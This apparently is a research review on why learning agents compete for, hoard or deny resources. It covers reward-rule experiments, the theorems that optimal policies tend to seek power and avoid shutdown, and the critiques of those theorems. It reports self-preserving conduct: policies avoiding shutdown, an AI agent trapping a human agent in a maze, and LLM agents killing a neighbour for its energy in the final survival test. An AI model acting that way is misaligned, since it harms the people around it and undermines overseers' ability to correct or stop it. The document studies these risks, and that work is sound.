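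In Lux, agents have a reason to save fuel for a known need, because a city must burn stored fuel to get through the night. Early in training, teams built more city tiles than they could supply and lost whole cities. Later they slowed their growth to match the fuel available.

None of these worlds produced a clear case of agents hoarding resources as a reserve against an uncertain future. The nearest cases come from earlier experiments. In hide-and-seek, the hiders locked boxes they did not need, but they did so to keep them from the seekers. In the commons game, an agent that defended a territory left apples unpicked so that it could eat the new apples that grew from them.

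The absence of such cases is weak evidence against a tendency to hoard, because agents had little to gain from hoarding in these worlds. Food returns at a steady average rate in most of them, and anything left over at the end of an episode is worthless. A better test would make the food supply fail at unpredictable times and let agents store food for a small penalty. An agent should then store an extra unit whenever the chance of needing it, multiplied by its value in a shortage, exceeds the penalty. Storing more than that would suggest a more general tendency to accumulate.

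### From striking cases to frequencies

In these experiments, which use several learning methods and very different worlds, agents learned to kill, wall off and obstruct one another. Agents therefore readily learn denial by trial and error when the rules reward it, even when the designers provided no weapon. Published demonstrations are a poor sample for estimating how often denial would appear across all the worlds researchers could build.

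Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers build 100 worlds and agents learn denial in 20 of them. If the researchers publish 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the other 80, denial appears in about two thirds of the published worlds, although its true rate is one in five. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know how many worlds the researchers tried.

Researchers also make selections before training starts. Suarez and colleagues adjusted the rules of Neural MMO over several rounds to balance them. They acknowledge that some may see this as "cherrypicking environment design", and reply that this is "precisely the objective". That is reasonable if the goal is a world that produces complex behaviour, but a world chosen for that purpose cannot represent worlds in general.

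Papers also tend to give peaceful results less attention. Zheng, Trott and colleagues mention that their agents did not block each other only when discussing why a tax policy trained on AI agents might work differently with people. They might not have mentioned it at all if the human players had not blocked. A second paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2021), presents three examples of emergent behaviour, including specialisation and tax avoidance. Blocking is not one of them, but a list of highlights would probably leave out behaviour that did not occur.

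Garbus and Pollack found the run with tolerated theft so interesting that they analysed it separately and left it out of their main averages. They also reported how many runs showed the pattern, and most did not. Those counts come from repeated training in one small family of worlds, all of which they had designed to bring agents together at night.

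## What happens when the reward or the training partners change

Researchers can avoid part of this selection problem by keeping the world fixed and changing only what the agents are rewarded for or which agents they train with. Any difference in behaviour then comes from that change.

### One world, four reward rules

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, present a simulator that lets a researcher swap the reward rule and leave everything else alone. In their demonstration, three agents choose at each step which source to collect from, and each can collect one unit. A unit is worth 0, 3, 5 or 30 points depending on the source, and the valuable ones are in short supply. Travelling costs up to 1.5 points. The agents cannot attack or block each other, so they compete only by choosing the same source. They learn independently, and the researchers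 ran each of four reward rules ten times:

- Individual: each agent earns the value of what it collects, less its travel.
- Shared: every agent earns the average of all the agents' individual rewards.
- Fair: each agent earns (1 − δ) times its own reward plus δ times the lowest agent's reward, with δ between 0 and 1.
- Penalty: each agent earns its individual reward, less a charge when agents request too many resources.

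With shared reward, the agents stopped competing, spread out over the sources, and collected the most units and points. Individual and fair rewards gave similar results, with the fewest units and points but a more even split. Results under the penalty rule fell in between, with two agents competing for the most valuable resource while the third took the next best.

A simplified version with invented supplies shows why. Each source yields one unit per step, agents at the same source are equally likely to get it, and travel doesn't reduce reward. Under the penalty rule, every agent at an overcrowded source loses the same fixed amount of reward.

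| Reward rule | Where the agents settle | Units per step | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | All three at the 30-point source | 1 | 30 |
| Penalty of between 5 and 12 points | Two at the 30-point source, one at the 5-point source | 2 | 35 |
| Shared | One each at the 30-, 5- and 3-point sources | 3 | 38 |

With individual rewards, a one-in-three chance of 30 points averages 10 points, more than a certain 5, so no agent leaves the crowded source. The fairness term does not change this, because the lowest reward is zero while any agent goes without, and the term then shrinks the value of every choice by the same factor.

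A drawback of shared reward was that one agent always ended up collecting the resource with the smallest positive value. In the simplified version, that agent collects 3 points per step, compared with an average of 10 under individual rewards. Its reward still rises to about 12.7, because every agent receives the average. Whether it is better or worse off depends on whether the resources matter in themselves or only through the reward.

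### The difficulty of rewarding the group

Shared reward is also harder to learn from as a group grows. An agent in a large group earns most of its reward for things other agents did, so its reward gives it little information about its own actions. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason for not training agents on the group's total reward. The paper adds that a designer may not have access to every agent's reward, for example because of privacy, and that agents trained this way adapt too closely to their particular partners.

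A mixture of individual and collective reward avoids some of these problems. For their apple-tree game, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues recorded 500 episodes of random play and ranked them by how well the group coped after losing some of its apples. They fitted a reward function to this ranking and added each agent's own consumption to it. Some of the fitted rewards preserved the apples only by making agents eat very little, so the researchers chose a version that also scored well on consumption.

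Two agents with individual rewards gathered in the same corner and competed for the same apples. With the mixed reward, one agent roamed while the other stayed near the right-hand edge, and the pair ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes. In a larger world with four agents and three trees, agents with the mixed reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents with individual rewards. Average consumption was also higher with the mixed reward, at 22.9 apples compared with 16.7. Agents moving at random ate the last apple in all 50 episodes, so the agents with individual rewards had learned some restraint.

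### Rewards that depend on who is ahead

Hughes and colleagues kept individual rewards and subtracted a penalty for inequality, using a model from behavioural economics. Agent *i* learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *N* is the number of agents, and *e* is a running total in which older rewards fade:

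$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

The running total is needed because two agents seldom eat on the same step. The setting λ and the discount factor γ together determine how quickly old rewards fade. The α term penalises an agent for being behind others, and the β term penalises it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

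Groups of five agents played two games. Harvest is a version of the commons game. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if agents keep a distant river clean. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow until someone cleans. Cleaning earns no direct reward, so each agent does better by eating apples while others clean.

The agents have a beam in both games. When it hits, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, and a miss has no penalty. Tagging in Gathering and the original commons game removed the target and had no penalty for the shooter. Here the target stays in place, so an agent that cares only about its own apples gains from a hit only if the target learns to stay away or eat less.

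Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both games. One reason in Harvest may be that fines don't remove agents from play, whereas the tags that reversed the collapse in the original commons game did. Harvest also has slower regrowth, fewer agents and a different learning method than that game, and these differences may have contributed too.

| Game | Agents averse to being behind | Agents averse to being ahead |
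|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five | Small improvement when all five had the aversion |
| Cleanup | No improvement | Large improvement, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning |

The agents averse to being behind were the ones that punished others. In Harvest, they fined agents that took too many apples, and the apples lasted longer. Fining can benefit an agent with only the α term even when it gains no apples. Suppose four agents each have a running total of 2 and a heavy harvester has 10. Each of the four loses 5/4 × 8 = 10 points per step. If one of them fines the harvester, it loses 1 point and the harvester's total drops to −40. The agent that issued the fine is then 1 point behind the other three, which adds a penalty of 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 points, so it loses 4.75 points in that step instead of 10.

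Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why the fines fall mainly on over-harvesters. In Harvest, an agent that keeps away from the shooter to avoid fines also leaves apples to regrow. Agents that fine others also have reason to leave each other alone, because each could retaliate. In Cleanup, fining an agent does little to make it learn to clean, which may be why punishment did not help there. Aversion to being ahead did help, since cleaning creates apples for others, which reduces an agent's lead.

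When the researchers delayed the inequality penalty, it stopped helping. They conclude that the penalty helps because it punishes over-harvesting immediately, whereas the damage to the apples takes much longer to affect anyone's reward.

Each successful fine used as punishment destroyed 51 points, the reward for 51 apples. Agents averse to being ahead avoided this waste but were easy to exploit, and Cleanup needed a large share of them in the group.

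In a smaller test in the same work, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the other's uneaten apples, but it got none of them itself. Hughes and colleagues report that their self-interested baseline agents, which had no reason to press the button, did not press it. Agents averse to being behind did, even though their reward was designed to encourage cooperation.

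Both inequality terms require an agent to know every other agent's reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaced this knowledge with an estimate. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to the other agents' observations and actions. In Clean Up, inequality-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much.

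The estimated rewards worked less well in Commons Harvest, partly because the large beam penalty dominated what the model learned. Agents that saw the true rewards collected the most there, but one agent got nearly all of the extra. The method requires less information than sharing the true rewards, but it still gives each agent the others' observations and actions during training.

### Agents that pay each other

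Agents can also change one another's rewards through payments. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* describes an existing method, Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), in which each agent learns how much to pay the others for what they do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, LIO agents learned to cooperate under the original payoffs, but cooperation broke down when the researchers rescaled all the payoffs. The agents' learned payments suited the old scale. Inequality aversion did not bring cooperation at either scale, and it needed careful tuning.

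The alternative that the paper proposes, DRIVE, uses a fixed rule for the payments, and the agents learn how to behave given that rule:

1. An agent whose last step went at least as well as it had expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If there are several neighbours, each agent uses the lowest difference.

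In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both have behaved this way throughout, and the cooperator's steps go worse than it expects, so it sends nothing. The defector sends 4, and the cooperator replies with 0 − 4 = −4. After the exchange, the defector has 0 and the cooperator has 4. Two cooperators still get 3 each, and two defectors still get 1 each. Cooperating is now the best response to both a cooperator (3 against 0) and a defector (4 against 1). This remains true if every payoff is multiplied by ten, because the differences grow by the same factor.

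The paper proves that the incentives favour cooperation in games of this kind, but not that agents will always learn to cooperate. DRIVE also depends on every agent running the exchange. A defector that could opt out would keep its 4 points, so someone who controls how all the agents learn has to impose the rule.

Other researchers keep the rewards unchanged and alter how agents respond to each other. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent models its opponent, with the aim of cooperating without altered rewards or a choice of partners. In the most similar methods, an agent learns a cooperative policy and an uncooperative one, and switches between them based on the other player's behavior.

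### Changing the training partners

In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) varied which agents learned together in a single world. They put 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. The 448 cooperators produce a resource wherever they stand, and the 192 defectors only consume it. These roles are fixed, and each agent learns only whether to stay, move left or move right. Its reward rises with the amount of resource on its patch and falls with the number of agents there.

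Zhang and Zhao trained the agents for 200 episodes, froze their policies, and measured clustering as the variance in the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean. Random placement gives a value of about 1. They also combined cooperators and defectors from different training runs. Welfare is the sum of all the agents' payoffs.

| Cooperators trained with | Cooperators tested with | Clustering | Welfare |
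|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors moving at random | Defectors moving at random | 24.7 | 1,759 |
| Defectors moving at random | Defectors that had learned | 45.6 | 883 |
| Defectors that were also learning | Defectors moving at random | 11.0 | 2,022 |
| Defectors that were also learning | Defectors that had learned | 7.9 | 1,977 |
| Nobody (all agents move at random) | Defectors moving at random | 0.94 | 2,199 |

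Cooperators cluster because they learn to move towards richer patches. On a poor patch with one richer neighbouring patch, cooperators trained with random defectors moved towards the richer patch with probability 0.71 and away from it with probability 0.08. Each cooperator that arrives adds to the resource there, which attracts more cooperators. When Zhang and Zhao removed this preference from a simplified copy of the learned policies, the clusters disappeared.

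The same defectors weakened clustering or made it much stronger, depending on whom the cooperators had trained with. Clustering also made the group worse off. Total production depends only on the number of cooperators, so gathering in one place produces almost nothing extra but makes the patches more crowded. None of these agents could exclude another, so the experiment is about competition for good locations, not denial.

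The effect of training partners also depended on how long training lasted. Over episodes 1,400 to 1,600, clustering averaged 20.3 when both cooperators and defectors learned and 24.9 when only cooperators did, a much smaller gap than after 200 episodes. Learning defectors may therefore have mostly delayed the clustering. Learning cooperators clustered more than random movers in every combination of learning speeds that Zhang and Zhao tried, so they sought resources whichever partners they trained with, though to varying degrees.

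Changing the reward had a larger effect. Zhang and Zhao added a toll equal to the loss each agent causes others in its patch by crowding them. When both types learned, clustering fell from 7.9 to 1.06 and welfare rose to 2,203, about the same as under random movement. When only cooperators learned, clustering fell from 24.7 to 10.2, and the toll recovered about 63% of the lost welfare.

### Separate rewards as a starting point

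These experiments strongly support part of the environment-specific explanation. In the same world and with the same learning method, three agents either crowded around one source or divided up the sources, depending on the reward rule. In the two-room test, whether an agent destroyed another's apples also depended on the reward. Neither scarcity nor an available means of denial was enough to determine the outcome.

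Defenders of default convergence can reply that every improvement took deliberate work. Researchers had to pool the rewards, tune the inequality penalties, install a payment rule in every agent or calculate a toll. Mohamed and colleagues note that independent learners fail to cooperate in each of the three games they studied. Omohundro allowed for deliberate counteraction, which includes changing the reward. Separate rewards may also be common outside the laboratory. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to report their objectives to one another.

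That reply shows that competition is common when designers give agents separate selfish rewards. Default convergence is a wider claim about agents with very different goals. Two agents rewarded for eating apples both want apples from the start, so default convergence isn't needed to explain their rivalry. A closer test would reward one agent for apples and another for something unrelated, then check whether the second still took or guarded things the first needed. The experiments here mostly changed whose gains counted towards an agent's reward, while the resource stayed valuable throughout.

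The shared-reward result also doesn't contradict the claim about acquisition. In Maisonhaute and colleagues' simulator, agents with a shared reward collected more resources than agents with individual rewards. They stopped competing because they had the same goal, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. To find out how often agents with different goals seek the same resources, researchers have to vary the goals, for example by averaging over many randomly chosen reward functions.

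## Whether competition appears across many possible goals

A calculation can cover far more goals than a training run. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) fixed the rules of a world and considered what the best policy would do under every possible assignment of rewards to its states, without training any agents.

### How much an agent could achieve

The worlds in question have a finite number of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function attaches a number to every state. Turner and colleagues write POWER in capitals, to set it apart from the everyday word, and define it as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

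$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions, and *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) is the discounted reward that the best policy for *R* collects from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't choose its starting state. A reward of 1 on every later step has a discounted sum of γ/(1 − γ), which the fraction in front rescales to 1. POWER is therefore the reward per step that a perfect planner would get, averaged over goals.

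Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of the two rewards. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in which the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state from which it must return at once. Its POWER at γ = 0.9 is about 0.59, below 2/3 because it can collect the neighbouring state's reward only every other step.

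Which state has the most POWER depends on 𝒟, the distribution over goals. If 𝒟 contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

### What a rival costs

In an invented example, an agent in a hallway can settle permanently in any one of three rooms. The best of *n* independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the hallway has a POWER of 3/4. If a rival locks two of the rooms, the agent has to take the remaining one, which is worth 1/2 on average, a loss of 1/4.

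For a third of possible goals, though, the open room is the one the agent wanted anyway, and removing the rival gains nothing. For the other two thirds, the average gain is 3/8. If removing the rival also costs the agent *c* reward per step, the share of goals for which it is worthwhile is 2/3 − *c* + *c*³/3:

| Cost of removing the rival, per step | Share of goals for which removal is worthwhile |
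|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 21% |

With a penalty of 0.2, removal still brings a net gain on average, because its average benefit is 0.25, but it is a net loss for most goals. Denial can therefore be useful on average without being useful for most goals, even with the same rival and the same rooms.

This rival also locks rooms it does not use. A rival that only occupies one room, chosen without regard to the agent's goal, does much less harm. With three rooms, the agent's average falls from 3/4 to 2/3. With ten rooms, it falls by 1/110, and the agent loses nothing for nine goals in ten. So two agents with unrelated goals do not necessarily interfere with each other in a shared world, but they do when one of them can close off many outcomes at once or when most outcomes need the same input, such as fuel. Gathering is an extreme case because both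 agents want only the same apples.

### What the theorems establish

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, and count each arrangement equally. Suppose three end states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. A left-hand door leads to one of them and a right-hand door to the other two. The best end state is behind the right-hand door in four of the six arrangements.

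The same holds for any rewards. Whenever an arrangement favours the left, swapping the left state's reward with that of a state on the right produces an arrangement that favours the right. Each left-favouring arrangement is paired with a different right-favouring one, so left-favouring arrangements can never outnumber right-favouring ones.

The theorems extend this swapping argument to larger worlds, under conditions that differ with what is being compared:

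- **States.** One state has at least as much POWER as another, for at least as many arrangements as not, if it offers a renamed copy of everything worth doing from the other. "Worth doing" means that some reward function makes it the single best course.
- **Actions.** The options that follow one action must contain a renamed copy of those that follow the other, and the agent must have no other way into either region. The action with more options is then best for at least as many arrangements.
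- **Long-run destinations.** Here the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. One set of destinations must contain a renamed copy of the other, and the two sets must share no states with the agent's other worthwhile destinations.

Turner and colleagues say the symmetries needed for states and actions are hard to satisfy, but they expect many familiar environments to meet the condition on destinations. They mainly apply their results to shutdown. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually reach many, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

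The result covers where optimal policies tend to end up, but not the route they take. In one of the paper's examples, passing through a high-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, which can be high even when only a minority of goals benefit greatly. The same difficulty applies to the example of the rival in the hallway.

These worlds have only one decision-maker. A rival with a fixed policy can be treated as part of the world, and removing it then keeps more options open if the agent can still do the equivalent of everything it could do with the rival present. This condition plausibly holds in Gathering, but it fails in Wolfpack, where a wolf needs a partner for the larger reward, and among Garbus and Pollack's foragers, who needed someone to trade with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate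 resources "to the detriment of any other agents". They do not prove this, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### Two agents on a grid

In the series *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) added a second agent and used calculations to study whether AI systems that learn faster than people do would compete with them by default. They did the work at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. Agent H represents a human and agent A represents a powerful AI. Both move around a grid, and each pair of positions is one state of the world.

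1. Harris and Suo drew a pair of reward functions at random, one for each agent. Each function gives every pair of positions a reward between 0 and 1.
2. They calculated H's best policy while A moved at random, to represent a human who learns before the AI exists.
3. They froze H's policy and calculated A's best policy against it. The AI learns so much faster, on this assumption, that the human appears to stand still.
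4. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged each agent's discounted reward from every state.

The result is a version of POWER for each agent. For H it is

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s\mid\gamma,\pi_A)-R_H(s)\right]$$

and A's version swaps the two agents. H's policy π<sub>*H*</sub> is the best one for a world without a capable AI, so this formula measures how well H does with outdated habits. Harris and Suo chose this order because two agents that adapt to each other can settle into several different Nash equilibria, and POWER would then have no single value.

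The measure of conflict is the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. A positive correlation means that the agents tend to value the same states, and a negative correlation means that states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

On a three-by-three grid with 81 states, the two agents' POWER necessarily had a correlation of 1 when their reward functions were identical. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because A was the better planner and had the same reward function. When the reward functions were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5, and H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner.

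Harris and Suo then mixed the two cases. With probability β they gave both agents the same reward function, and otherwise drew two independent ones. The POWER correlation rose from −0.5 to 1 as β increased, crossing zero at about β = 0.2. They call the negative correlation at β = 0 "instrumental misalignment-by-default" and conclude that agents with unrelated final goals will, on average, compete. They concede that how the correlation changes between the extremes depends on how they mixed the goals. They warn that correlation would be a poor measure of alignment outside such examples, because two agents could agree about most states and still disagree about the ones that matter most.

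### Mazes, blocked corridors and planning horizons

Harris and Suo ran a larger test in a 31-cell maze, still with independent goals. In the first version, agents could share a cell. In the second, they could not, so one agent could block another.

| Discount factor | POWER correlation, agents can share a cell | POWER correlation, agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
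| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban reduced conflict between short-sighted agents. Standing next to each other now restricted both agents, so both valued states where they were apart. In one pair of states, H's POWER had been higher when A stood beside it in a corridor (0.680) than when A stood at a junction with more options (0.653). Under the ban, the corridor value fell to 0.640 and the junction value to 0.651, which reversed the order.

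Far-sighted agents conflicted more sharply. A's POWER was highest exactly when H was inside a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and A was close enough to trap H there. Harris and Suo noticed signs of this only once the discount factor exceeded about 0.9, and its abrupt appearance surprised them.

Blocking the corridor is a clear case of denial, with no reward attached and no particular goal behind it. But high POWER measures the value of having the option to block, not how often A would use it. Harris noted that an agent standing in the corridor's mouth gives up some of its own freedom, and that A preferred keeping its options open to confining H.

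The conflict in the corridor arises because each reward depends on where both agents stand. When H moves, A's reward changes too, so A benefits from confining H and gaining more control over their joint position. Nothing in the maze runs out, so the kind of scarcity found in the apple games is not the cause.

The agents were at odds even when they could pass through each other because each agent's reward depended partly on the other's location, although their goals were unrelated to each other. If each reward had depended only on the agent's own cell, then without physical contact each agent's POWER would have depended only on its own position, and the correlation across all combinations would have been exactly zero. Goals in a shared world often overlap in this way, as when two people want different things done with one house. An agent that wants apples, however, cares where its rival stands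 only because the rival eats them.

The asymmetry between the agents also limits the result. H never adapts to A, so some of its losses come from following an outdated policy. But in most of these runs, especially on the no-contact grids, A's POWER was nearly the same wherever H stood. Competition between two equal learners, as in Gathering, could look quite different, and Harris and Suo acknowledge that their model offers little insight into such cases.

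The paper describes its findings as proofs that the phenomena can exist, selected from hundreds of experiments, and not as a systematic survey. It also reports that results depended fairly strongly on how A behaves while H is learning, but does not study this in detail. All the policies are exact solutions for tiny grids, computed without training a neural network, so the experiments address which behaviors would be worthwhile but not whether training would produce them.

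### Random desires and the cost of acting on them

The philosopher Gallow reaches a weaker conclusion from a similar starting point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires, and counts an act as favoured if Sia has more than a 1 in *n* chance of choosing it from *n* available acts.

Gallow finds that Sia, an agent with random desires, tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

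Such a tendency can be modest. In another invented example, Sia can take one outcome for certain or choose one of two coin flips, each between two other outcomes. If all five outcomes have independent uniform values, she takes the certain one about 38% of the time, compared with 33% if she chose at random. This is because a single outcome's value is more likely to be very high or very low than a coin flip's, which is the average of two, and Sia can decline the certain outcome when its value is low.

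Gallow's main objection is that acquiring resources has drawbacks. Great wealth would help most people with most of their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and may fail. If Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling resources delays the milk. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be tiny for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about its desires.

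The hallway table also shows that a modest penalty for removing the rival is enough to make leaving it in place the better choice for most goals. In the training experiments, the designers determined whether removing a rival was worthwhile by writing penalties into the rules, such as MAgent's small penalty for attacking.

The tendency Gallow describes, towards having more choices later, closely resembles the one Turner and colleagues proved. They disagree mainly about whether to call it power. Gallow notes that having more options is not always an advantage, because they take longer to consider and may provoke resentment and competition from others.

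Gallow knows a natural way to spread probabilities over desires but not over decisions. This deeper problem also affects the debate about trained agents. Averaging over goals addresses the objection that a result reflects only one reward, but not that it reflects only one world. Harris and Suo chose their world, just as Leibo and colleagues chose Gathering.

### When more power is a matter of taste

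Tarsney partly defends the general claim. In this account, an agent chooses between branches of a decision tree, and each branch gives it access to a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The agent's goals are random in a minimal sense: any reshuffling of values among outcomes is equally likely, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. Tarsney proves how such an agent chooses when one branch gives more power than another, under four definitions of "more":

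| What the more powerful branch offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other branch offers, and others besides | More likely to take it than not |
| Every lottery the other branch offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | Almost certain to take it |
| The first of these, after renaming the outcomes | At least as likely to take it |
| The second of these, after renaming the outcomes | More likely to take it than not |

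Tarsney admits that the first two results are close to obvious, but they imply that an agent with any real preferences will accept some small risk to reach a branch that offers improvement in every direction. General-purpose resources such as money or energy come close to offering such improvement, though Tarsney grants that treating them as useful for every possible end is an idealisation.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two definitions will rarely rank them. The two versions with renaming rank more pairs of branches, but all four still leave many unranked. Tarsney also proves that no definition could rank every pair of choices and still predict what random agents do. The proof compares two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other branch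 lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest.

| Agent | Value of ruling one outcome out | Value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Neither branch gives more power to both agents. Predicting the choice requires knowing how the agent's values are distributed, but the argument was supposed to work without that information.

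The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, so most agents will find the prospect attractive whatever their goals, unless they already expect a very good outcome or the attempt has serious downsides. Tarsney thinks the general claim may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many agents, where nobody can hope for such control and seeking it is risky.

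Small training worlds may be closer to Tarsney's exception than they appear. In two-player Gathering, an agent that tags its only rival controls every apple on the map until the rival returns. With twelve agents on the open commons map, a single tag gives far less control. If Tarsney is right, denial should look most like a general tendency in two-agent games, so they are a poor guide to crowded ones.

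Tarsney leaves open whether seeking power means taking it from others, because several agents can hold power in this sense at once. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete control over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Learning agents in a shared world are usually in that position, since their rewards give them no reason to defer.

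### From counting goals to predicting agents

Thorstad objects to inferring what agents will pursue from what would help with many goals. He also points out that arguments about catastrophe depend on a stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and contends that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. The resource contests in this literature require only that many agents pursue resources, so much of the criticism does not apply to them. One part still does, because the theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open, and Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that the results extend to accumulating resources.

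Another objection is to the counting of states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it can only move around, for instance by counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem that favoured avoiding shutdown now favours entering Dreamland. Defenders can accept that result, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want.

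In the hallway example, a sealed room with five corners, each with its own independent reward, would have a POWER of 5/6, more than the 3/4 of three separate rooms. A defender can fairly answer that few goals distinguish between the corners of a room, while matter and energy affect many things that goals are about. But this answer relies on a judgement about which goals are likely, and the point of counting every arrangement equally was to avoid such judgements. Turner has since pointed out that convergence largely disappears if goals can depend on an agent's entire history of actions and observations, because every action then leaves equally many possible histories open.

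Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. A person who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime. The person's kindness is still not luck, because upbringing and moral learning did not choose those values by shuffling, and training does not choose an agent's values that way either. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that their result is a reasonable expectation only without prior information and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

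The most serious reservation about trained agents comes from Turner, who later added a warning to his own posts explaining the theorems. He calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He came to see reward as more like a setting that controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and he treats what the network ends up pursuing as a separate question. If so, an average over reward functions would describe the best policies for those rewards, which may differ from the policies that training produces.

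In Gathering, the best policy did not change with network size, but smaller networks learned to tag less than larger ones, so the policy agents learn can differ from the best one.

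## Language-model agents under scarcity

The agents in the training experiments began with no knowledge, so they learned everything they did to their rivals from reward in that world. An agent built on a language model, a network trained to predict text, starts with a great deal of knowledge from that text, which includes accounts of wars, price cartels and overfishing, and probably papers about Gathering. Its developers have usually also trained it to be helpful and to avoid causing harm. In most studies, it learns nothing from the game itself. Researchers describe the situation in a prompt, the model replies with an action, and its network stays the same throughout.

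A language-model agent may compete because the rules reward it, because the prompt's wording suggests it, or because of the model's existing tendency to compete, often called its prior. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the payoffs, the wording, or the model while keeping the other two fixed, but few studies do all three.

### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid without giving them a goal. The setup was inspired by Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Agents use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and they die when they run out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, send messages, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

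In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. The researchers ran it with the standard prompt and again with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, standard prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" sentence added | Trials with sharing, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
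| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

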